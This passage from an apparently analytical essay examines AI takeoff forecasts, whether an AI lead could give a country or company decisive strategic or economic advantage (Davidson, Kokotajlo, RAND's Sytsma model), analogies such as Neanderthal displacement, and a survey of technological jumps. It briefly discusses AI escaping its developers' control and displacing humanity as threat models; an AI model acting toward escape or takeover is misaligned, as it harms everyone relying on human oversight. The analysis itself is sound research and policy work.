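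One of his examples is the computer chip. By the 2010s, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of chips every two years. Research effort had doubled a little over four times, while density had doubled more than twenty times, so *r* was about 5. That is high enough for a feedback loop to accelerate, even though ideas had become much harder to find. Progress in chips did not explode, because the chips were not doing the research themselves.

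Thorstad's doubts about intelligence itself are harder to answer. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess. In the *r* model, the number of AI researchers can explode without any of them becoming much cleverer. But steady gains in chess ratings add up, because every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Nobody has a comparable scale for general reasoning, so we can't say how clever the AI at the end of an explosion would be.

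Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to *r*, this implies an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, far below Eth and Davidson's range.

According to Smith, Naam's reasons are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computers, and that progress had not accelerated. METR's investigation has since weakened the last reason. Mowshowitz explains that the acceleration becomes clear only with data on unreleased models, which Naam did not have in September. Naam's other reasons don't depend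 on whether progress has accelerated. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November, though they agree that progress has accelerated. According to Smith, they found that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This fits Tadepalli's view that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration. Spending can't grow exponentially forever, so an acceleration that depends on it should eventually end, whereas one that came from AI's own work might continue.

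### Would people still be the bottleneck?

Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", thinks people read too much into Anthropic's 26 per cent. Handing tasks to an AI is different from automating a whole process, which may or may not speed up progress. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks. On Anthropic's scale, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

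His main evidence comes from software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. Demirer and colleagues found much the same gap between code and releases. Narayanan also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If laboratories all rely on similar models, their ideas may become more alike, and they may publish more papers without making more discoveries.

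Software is a good precedent for the present, when AI does part of the work. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if AI could also do the work between tasks, as people who expect an explosion think it will. *TasteVal* suggests that AI could do at least some of this work. Narayanan partly concedes the point, since he considers research that runs without people dangerous and wants governments to regulate it. He values the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, so a company that removed it to go faster would also lose a safeguard.

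### Does an explosion matter?

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and increasingly doubts that it is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be so in most or all respects. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. In November he raised the same doubt about the safety debate, because he thinks most of it assumes that the danger comes from an explosion.

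He is right that much of the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. AI that took fifteen years to surpass people at everything would still transform the world. It could displace most workers, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. A government that prepared only for a sudden explosion would be unprepared for this slower change.

But speed affects how much anyone can do about it. Legislatures often take years to pass a law, and researchers need time to find out whether a new model is safe before they use it to build the next one. Over fifteen years, both could make mistakes and correct them. If several generations of AI arrived within a few months, developers would have to rely on AI to check its own successors. Rivals who were slightly behind at the start might also have no time to catch up.

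## Whether a lead in AI would last

In late 2026 the leading AI companies are only months apart. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and none has stayed well ahead of the other two for long. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap in user ratings between the best chatbot and the tenth-best shrank from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in the year to early 2025. But such figures cover only released models, and the leading companies also have stronger unreleased ones.

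The gap between the United States and China in AI narrowed during 2026. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu came top of a global ranking for coding agents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, but it was published by China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on companies that train their models on a rival's outputs.

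Time is a more useful measure than test scores for judging whether a lead in AI will last. A model that scores 94 per cent on a test is only three points behind one that scores 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes and may need many more months of work to catch up. The research group Epoch estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

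Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so the gap between closed and downloadable models is similar to the gap between the United States and China. A downloadable model is important even if it never tops a ranking, because its maker can't take it back. Anyone with enough computers can run it, alter it and build on it. Control of a closed model is worth less once people can download something nearly as good.

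### How followers catch up

Followers learn a lot from what leaders publish. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with a graph showing that it did better the longer it worked on a problem. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model. Even a leader that publishes no details shows its rivals what is possible, as the United States did when it dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

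A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can close such accounts, but they can't easily sell answers to millions of customers and keep all those answers from a competitor. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader but is less useful for overtaking it.

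People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and companies have offered individual researchers enormous sums to leave competitors and join them. Some people steal secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking trade secrets about the company's AI computers for the benefit of firms in China.

All of this spreads ideas much more easily than it spreads computers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. A follower that knows exactly how the leader trained a model may still lack the chips to train a similar one or run it for millions of users. A lead in AI may last longer if it makes the leader richer, because the leader can then buy more chips.

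### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought explored whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. The country would then have a decisive strategic advantage without having to attack anyone. Davidson describes his conclusions as tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

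If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI that can do any job, together with robots, would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is the same for every country. An economy growing in this way always grows at a rate of *kY*, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

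Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output, everyone else combined has 40, and the leader's output initially grows at 2 per cent a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's growth rate | Others' growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 2% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 25 | 120 | 60 | 4% | 2.0% | 67% |
| 40 | 300 | 86 | 10% | 2.9% | 78% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 100% | 3.8% | 96% |

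The others take 25 years to reach the leader's starting output and remain 25 years behind from then on. But the same delay leaves a much larger gap in output when the leader's economy is doubling every year. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after 50 years, so growth would have to slow before then, and the leader's final share depends on when it does.

The first difficulty is that the equation treats each country as if it grew alone, when trading partners share inventions and grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

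Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent of world output by leading in AI. He bases this on Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 per cent, between 1500 and 1900. He applies the eightfold increase to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, because the American share is already 25 per cent and could not itself rise eightfold. The ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent of the total, which he rounds to 70. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

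But much of that rise came before Britain had factories. If the American ratio only tripled, as Britain's share did between 1700 and 1870, it would be 3 to 3, and the United States would produce exactly half of world output. An alliance could more easily produce a majority. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half.

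### Dependence on others

No country makes everything it needs to grow. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to leave.

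This reply assumes that a break in trade would hurt both sides equally. If the leader in the example above fell from 60 units to 20 while the others fell only from 40 to 20, it would lose its majority at once. A country with the best AI but few chip factories might well suffer more than its suppliers.

The objection that most worries Davidson is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. To prevent this, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would lose them a great deal of money. Each company has a reason to sell even if the sale makes its country less dominant, because a company that sells advanced robots to Germany keeps the profit, while its whole country bears the loss when Germans learn how to build them.

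Much of the new technology might not start out in the leading country. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and skilled workers, most of which are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI directing German workers to make better robots in German factories, where those robots would then build more robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, perhaps by a group that had seized power in a coup, or by an alliance that extended today's export controls.

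An alliance of this kind might hesitate because of the precedent it would set. Imagine a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the 51 should wonder whether they will be among the 26. Davidson thinks this might not stop an alliance that shared an ideology or found a reliable way to promise not to split. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

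### Space, companies and bombs

Davidson separately considers resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on the planet. If countries claimed it in proportion to the size of their economies, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the energy and be no more dominant than before. It would get a larger share only if being first or strongest let it take nearly everything, and Davidson doesn't know whether either advantage would be enough.

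Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader produces 90 per cent of the world's output when technology reaches its limits. The others would normally catch up, because the leader would have nothing left to invent. But if the leader had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the others would remain far poorer even after matching its technology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space. A country strong enough to take that much energy might ignore the treaty, though its rivals would have good reason to act before it became that strong.

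A single company would have a much harder task. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months after acquiring $1 trillion of factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson estimates that just after AGI it would double once a year, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided to start the scenario after an intelligence explosion in software, when AI would be much better at designing robots. This change makes the company's success more plausible but still unlikely.

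Economic dominance also wouldn't automatically let a country rule others. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't give Russia orders. The policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will limit what any leader in AI can force on others. That limit would hold until the leader found a way to disable its rivals' weapons, which a country with 99 per cent of the world's output might eventually do.

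### Leads in ideas and leads in time

There is an older dispute about whether copying would keep pace with faster progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might be able to take over the world even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30 per cent or more.

He started from military history, arguing that at several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier. A fleet of iron steamships could have sunk any number of wooden ones, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated everyone in 1910. The German example is doubtful, because an army of 1939 would soon have run short of fuel and parts in a world that did not make them. But if a thirty-year lead was once enough, and progress became 10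 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough too, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

Kokotajlo expected the best AI projects to protect their lead by keeping their discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. Investors or governments would fund them. He expected leaks and spying to continue at about the usual rate, because people would still be doing them. Britain failed to keep its industrial techniques at home, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI company. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead by the time progress becomes very fast. For six months to be worth thirty years, progress would have to be 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

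In January 2021 he wrote, "My original argument was wrong," in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year. The company is three years ahead. If the rivals start discovering 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to keep its three-year lead.

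Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same happens if every project relies only on its own discoveries, and it happens to the two economies in Davidson's equation. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader gains a little more distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

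How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a company that could take over its government from within, for example by lobbying with the help of AI, wouldn't have to defeat it in a war. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

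His correction is less reassuring now than in 2021. AI companies publish less, and their own models do a growing share of their research, so more of each company's progress comes from its own work. If one company automated its research well before the others, it would depend much less on research done elsewhere. If several did so at about the same time, they would all speed up, and the number of months between them might hardly change.

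### Would copying speed up too?

In a 2025 reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal rate, it will make a century's worth of normal progress in the year a rival needs to copy one of its products. He added that spying would get harder, because AI would be doing the secret work and there would be fewer people to bribe.

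Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI as well. Copying should be easier than inventing, since the copier starts with clues such as the product itself, so AI that speeds up inventing should speed up copying too. Kokotajlo turned out to be thinking of followers without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of countries that could buy or build AI nearly as good.

Kokotajlo is right about followers without good AI, but a follower whose AI is only six months behind is a harder case. Davidson granted that if AI were improving extremely fast, German engineers using Chinese AI that was six months out of date might be too slow to copy American products. But software must eventually reach its limits, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build its factories and robots, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects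 the factories to come much sooner, and he also expects the leader to sabotage its rivals while it can. So the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn a few months of better software into a much larger physical economy. Factories take longer to build than software takes to improve, because even very clever engineers have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. This favours Davidson unless robots can soon build more robots very quickly.

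### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma, combines many of these forces in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in a useful amount of time. He stresses that such a lead would not by itself let a country coerce others.

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap is how many more computers, data centres and power supplies the leader has for running AI. All three are logarithms, so adding the same amount to a gap multiplies the leader's advantage by the same factor.

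If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change each year by

*βz* − *ax* for technology, and

*ρx* − *bz* for deployment.

The rates *a* and *b* (Sytsma writes them with the opposite sign) measure how fast each gap closes by itself, as the follower copies and catches up. A rate of 0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The other two numbers work in the leader's favour. Wider use gives developers experience and data that improve the technology, with strength *β*, and better technology leads more people to use it, with strength *ρ*. Sytsma assumes that *b* is always positive, so the lead grows whenever

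*βρ* > *ab*.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.14, their product is about 0.02. A lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1 and grows if they are both 0.2. If *a* is negative, so that the technology gap widens by itself, the condition for a lead to grow always holds. Sytsma uses this case to represent an intelligence explosion.

Scarce hardware changes the condition under which a lead lasts. The leader can't use more AI than its computers can run, which slows the feedback between using AI and improving it. But the leader can spend its extra income on more computers. If it invests enough, the shortage hurts the follower more, because the follower can't afford to match that investment.

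Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four archetypes, each starting with the same six-month head start.

| Archetype | What the technology gap does by itself | *βρ* | *ab* | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Closes at 25% a year | 0.005 | 0.063 | Leader and follower are back to parity |
| Stable gap | Closes at 15% a year | 0.08 | 0.023 | A moderate gap remains |
| Development flywheel | Closes at 20% a year | 0.81 | 0.04 | The gap is enormous |
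| Intelligence explosion | Widens at 10% a year | 0.01 | −0.01 | The gap is enormous |

The flywheel shows that a lead could become permanent without an intelligence explosion, even if followers copy quickly. The stable gap would also keep widening if a shortage of hardware didn't hold it back, because its *βρ* is larger than its *ab*.

### How often leads became extreme

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of its numbers. He varied the head start from three months to two years. He assumed that investment responds quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

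In 51 per cent of the runs, 2,024 in all, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In another 28 per cent, the model predicted a growing lead, but the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average by then. The lead faded in the remaining 21 per cent. A longer head start raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 per cent when investment was fast and from 39 to 58 per cent when it was slow, but it hardly affected how often the lead faded.

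These percentages mostly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose. He let the technology gap change at any rate between closing by 30 per cent a year and widening by 50 per cent, with every rate equally likely. About five-eighths of the runs, or some 2,500, therefore assumed a gap that widens by itself. Of these runs, 1,942, or about 78 per cent, ended in an extreme lead. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. In 80 of those 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two through the flywheel alone.

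The upper limit of 50 per cent rests on a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, then assumes that half of the improvement in software affects the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. The result is about 0.5 a year. But this is a fixed amount by which the leader would pull ahead each year, and the model multiplies it by the existing gap. This makes the lead grow faster and faster, which the original estimate does not imply.

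Sytsma had no historical evidence for *β* or *ρ* either, so he let both range from 0 to 1, which also favours the leader. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would halve every five years on their own, about 90 per cent of randomly chosen values of *β* and *ρ* still make the lead grow. The simulations are a good guide to which assumptions matter most, but they give no reason to think the chance of extreme dominance is about one half.

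Sytsma also assumes in his model that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Today it can't, as the gap between writing code and releasing software shows. He finds that a weaker assumption would change the size and timing of the gaps between countries but would not necessarily prevent a decisive lead. He leaves out trade in goods, war, alliances and the possibility that developers lose control of their AI. In the model, copying never gets easier as the follower falls further behind, although a country far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this could turn an unlimited gap into a very large but finite one.

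### When could a follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in extreme leads and let the follower intervene when the leader became five times as rich as the follower. Under the policy he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes its data centres harder to expand. Under ecosystem containment, the follower persuades other countries not to use the leader's AI. The table gives the percentage of extreme leads that each policy prevented.

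| Policy | Strength | If the technology gap widens by itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most in the runs with an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of extreme leads if it began early enough, twice the share it prevented when it began at the fivefold mark. Without an explosion, strong denial worked well over a wide range of starting times. Extreme leads also took longer to develop, so followers had more time to respond. However, the last column is based on only about 80 runs.

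The policies do poorly against an explosion largely because of how Sytsma set them up. The technology gap can widen by as much as 50 percentage points a year, and strong denial lowers that rate by only 6. In most of these runs, the gap would keep widening on its own whatever else the policy did. A measure that stopped the leader from using AI to improve its AI could work much better, but a follower would struggle to impose one.

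Denial also resembles American controls on chip sales to China, but in the model the weaker side imposes them, so the results don't show whether a leader's own export controls can preserve its lead. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls only if it controlled something the leader needed. The Netherlands and Taiwan do, through ASML and the chipmaker TSMC, but most countries don't.

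A follower that wants to act early has to do so when it knows least about whether the lead will last. In Sytsma's four examples, the gaps look the same while the head start lasts, and it becomes clear only later which leads will fade. He suggests watching how fast deployment and spending on hardware are growing, as well as whose model is best. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a separate RAND strategy paper lists the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage among five main uncertainties and advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. Its proposals include building better tools for finding out how advanced other countries' AI is and how much computing power they have.

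## How much analogies can prove

Davidson used Britain's rise to estimate how far an AI leader might outgrow other countries, and Kokotajlo used imaginary battles between steamships and wooden ships to judge how large a lead that leader would need. Both argued by analogy, taking something known about one case (which philosophers call the source) and inferring that something similar would be true of another (the target).

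People usually defend an analogy by listing similarities and attack it by listing differences. Counting them does not give the probability that two things share a further property, although John Stuart Mill thought it did. He reasoned that two things that agree in nine out of ten known properties have a 90 per cent chance of sharing the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that there is no agreed way to count properties, and that the person making the argument chooses which ones to mention.

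Extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. But life was more likely on the warmer Mars, because freezing temperatures make it harder for life to exist.

### Bartha's test

In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), the philosopher Paul Bartha gives two conditions for a good analogy. The features that the source and target share must be clearly connected to the result in the source, and nothing known about the target should prevent the same connection there. A difference between the two matters only if it removes something the connection in the source depended on.

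One of his examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. The analogous claim is that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, so to judge the analogy we have to look at why the result holds for rectangles. One proof uses the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. In a rectangle with sides *a* and *b*, the sum *a* + *b* is fixed and the product *ab* is the area. In a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the sum *ab* + *bc* + *ca* is fixed, and the product of those three terms is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. The fact about sums and products holds for three numbers as well as for two, so the cube has the largest volume.

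Historical cases don't come with proofs, but an analogy can sometimes lead to a correct prediction even when the causal link is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path. He guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between that property and the other twelve. He was right, but he offered the list as a reason to do the experiment. Bartha similarly claims only that a good analogy makes a conclusion worth investigating, which is a much weaker claim than that the conclusion is probable. An equivalent experiment on whether AI displaces humanity could cause that outcome, so nobody would want to run it.

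The philosopher John Norton doubts that any formal test can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks we have to examine the facts of each case. Bartha agrees that there is no universal formula. His conditions help an advocate and a critic identify which facts to argue about.

### From Neanderthals to AI

An important analogy compares AI and humans to modern humans and Neanderthals. Modern humans reasoned better than Neanderthals, or built on one another's ideas better, and the Neanderthals disappeared. AI will do both better than we do so, by analogy, it will displace us.

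Bartha's first condition requires that better reasoning, or better sharing of ideas, caused the replacement. But researchers still disagree about what caused it, and most of the proposed causes have no good counterpart in AI.

| Possible cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The newcomers had better tools or shared ideas more widely | Probably, since copies of an AI could pool what they learn |
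| The newcomers took the same game and shelter | Partly, since AI needs land and electricity but not food |
| Neanderthal groups were small and inbred | None, since there are more than 8 billion people |
| The climate changed | None |
| The newcomers absorbed Neanderthals by having children with them | None |

We can't tell from the Neanderthals' extinction which cause was most important, because a very small disadvantage would have been enough. Suppose there were 10,000 Neanderthals and their numbers fell by 4 per cent in each generation of 25 years. They would have died out in under 6,000 years, roughly as long as they overlapped with modern humans in Europe. Either slightly worse hunting or inbreeding could have caused such a decline. At the same rate, 8 billion people would last about 14,000 years, so an AI that displaced humanity within a century would have to do so by a much faster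 process.

The second condition concerns differences between the cases. Neanderthals didn't build modern humans or decide how many there would be, which may matter a great deal, whereas the fact that AI runs on silicon hardly matters. If the Neanderthals lost because a rival population multiplied independently in their territory, human control over the copying of AI removes part of the cause for as long as that control lasts.

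Other differences make displacement more likely. Modern humans may have had only a slight advantage over Neanderthals, while AI's advantage over us could become enormous. Counting every difference against the analogy is therefore a mistake, like thinking that a warmer Mars was a worse place for life.

The Neanderthal case is a reason to investigate whether AI could displace us, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is. It does refute the idea that general reasoners are safe from displacement because they can always adapt. The spread of farming across Europe is a better analogy because we know more about how farmers came to outnumber foragers. The nearest counterpart to those farmers would be companies or countries that expand faster because they use AI.

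### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about which comparisons are legitimate. Hanson compared a self-improving AI project to the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominance. Yudkowsky thought no past event was similar enough to self-improving AI for such comparisons to help.

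Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that an abstraction ignores some details to emphasise others, and that we should choose categories that suit our question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for how hard it hits, while its length and conductivity make it dangerous to hold up in a thunderstorm. Its texture and colour are irrelevant to both questions but essential if we want to hang it on a wall as decoration. For AI, Hanson chose the categories that economists use to study innovation and growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other data over decades. In these terms, he considered the arrival of humans, farming and industry relevantly similar to the arrival of machine minds.

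Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that we should ask where a category comes from. We might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing how it acts on nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He thought we needed that method to predict self-improving AI, because such AI would be as new as the origin of life once was. In his view, grouping it with brains, farming and industry came close to assuming the conclusion.

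He also found a gap in one of Hanson's examples. Hanson had said the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be very awkward to carry. We realise that shape matters when we imagine packing the bag, so the choice of category already depends on some understanding of causes.

Hanson answered that everything is new to us at some point, and that we can only make sense of it with categories we learned from older things. This is true, but the economists' tests support his comparison less than he suggested, because they tested ideas about growth in human economies, not a category that also includes machine minds. Yudkowsky's method has a weakness too. The prediction about hemlock is reliable because biochemists have tested their theories on many other molecules, but nobody in 2008 had a comparably well-tested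 theory of intelligence.

People may also call anything unprecedented when they dislike what the precedents imply. Yudkowsky discusses this in his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. After seeing many people sleep for about eight hours, we can be fairly confident that the next person will too, less confident about a cat, and much less confident about any comparison between sleep and death. One character asks whether software managers will now say that their projects differ from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. The other replies that such managers would be fools, which is easy to say about software because there are thousands of similar projects to check against.

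The two men agreed more about specific causes. Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, such as how much information leaks and whether winning once makes it easier to win again. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others, whereas farming and industry were much less one-sided, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor. We can look for each of these factors in AI directly, whether or not AI belongs in the same category as farming.

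### Three levels of comparison

Some disputes about the analogy with evolution continue because people are comparing different things. Steven Byrnes separates the process that searches for a mind from the mind it finds. In evolution, natural selection did the searching and the human brain was the result. In AI, researchers search among designs and training methods. A later proposal adds the effects on the world as a third level.

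Christiano's argument that natural selection was not aiming at technology belongs to the first level. So does Byrnes's doubt that AI developers will leave most of the design to an automatic search like evolution. Comparing brains with neural networks belongs to the second level, and can mislead if size is the only measure. For example, an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a human. The Neanderthal analogy is mainly about effects.

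A similarity at one level doesn't guarantee a similarity at another. An AI need not resemble a brain to do an accountant's job. Conversely, suppose a modest evolutionary change to an ape's brain produced a much more capable mind. To conclude from this that AI will transform the world suddenly, one has to assume that AI research will also find a modest change with a large effect on ability, and that a sudden gain in ability will have sudden effects on the world. If the first assumption is 70 per cent likely, and the second is 70 per cent likely given the first, the chance that both hold is 49 per cent. The second assumption didn't hold for humans, who took nearly 300,000 years to industrialise.

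### A survey of sudden jumps

People can cite the atomic bomb as evidence that AI will leap ahead, or the electric motor as evidence that it won't. AI Impacts tried to replace such favourite examples with a larger collection in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology for discontinuities.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* shows how they measured a jump, using an example in which a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new version reaches 800, the size of the jump is

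(800 − 600)/2 − 5 = 95 years.

The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Fourteen of the large jumps were also robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
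|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
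| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconductivity | About 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing from the list of jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths in the United States, which were already falling. The survey included only two trends in AI, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

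Some of the jumps were less useful than they look. As Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

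The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead.

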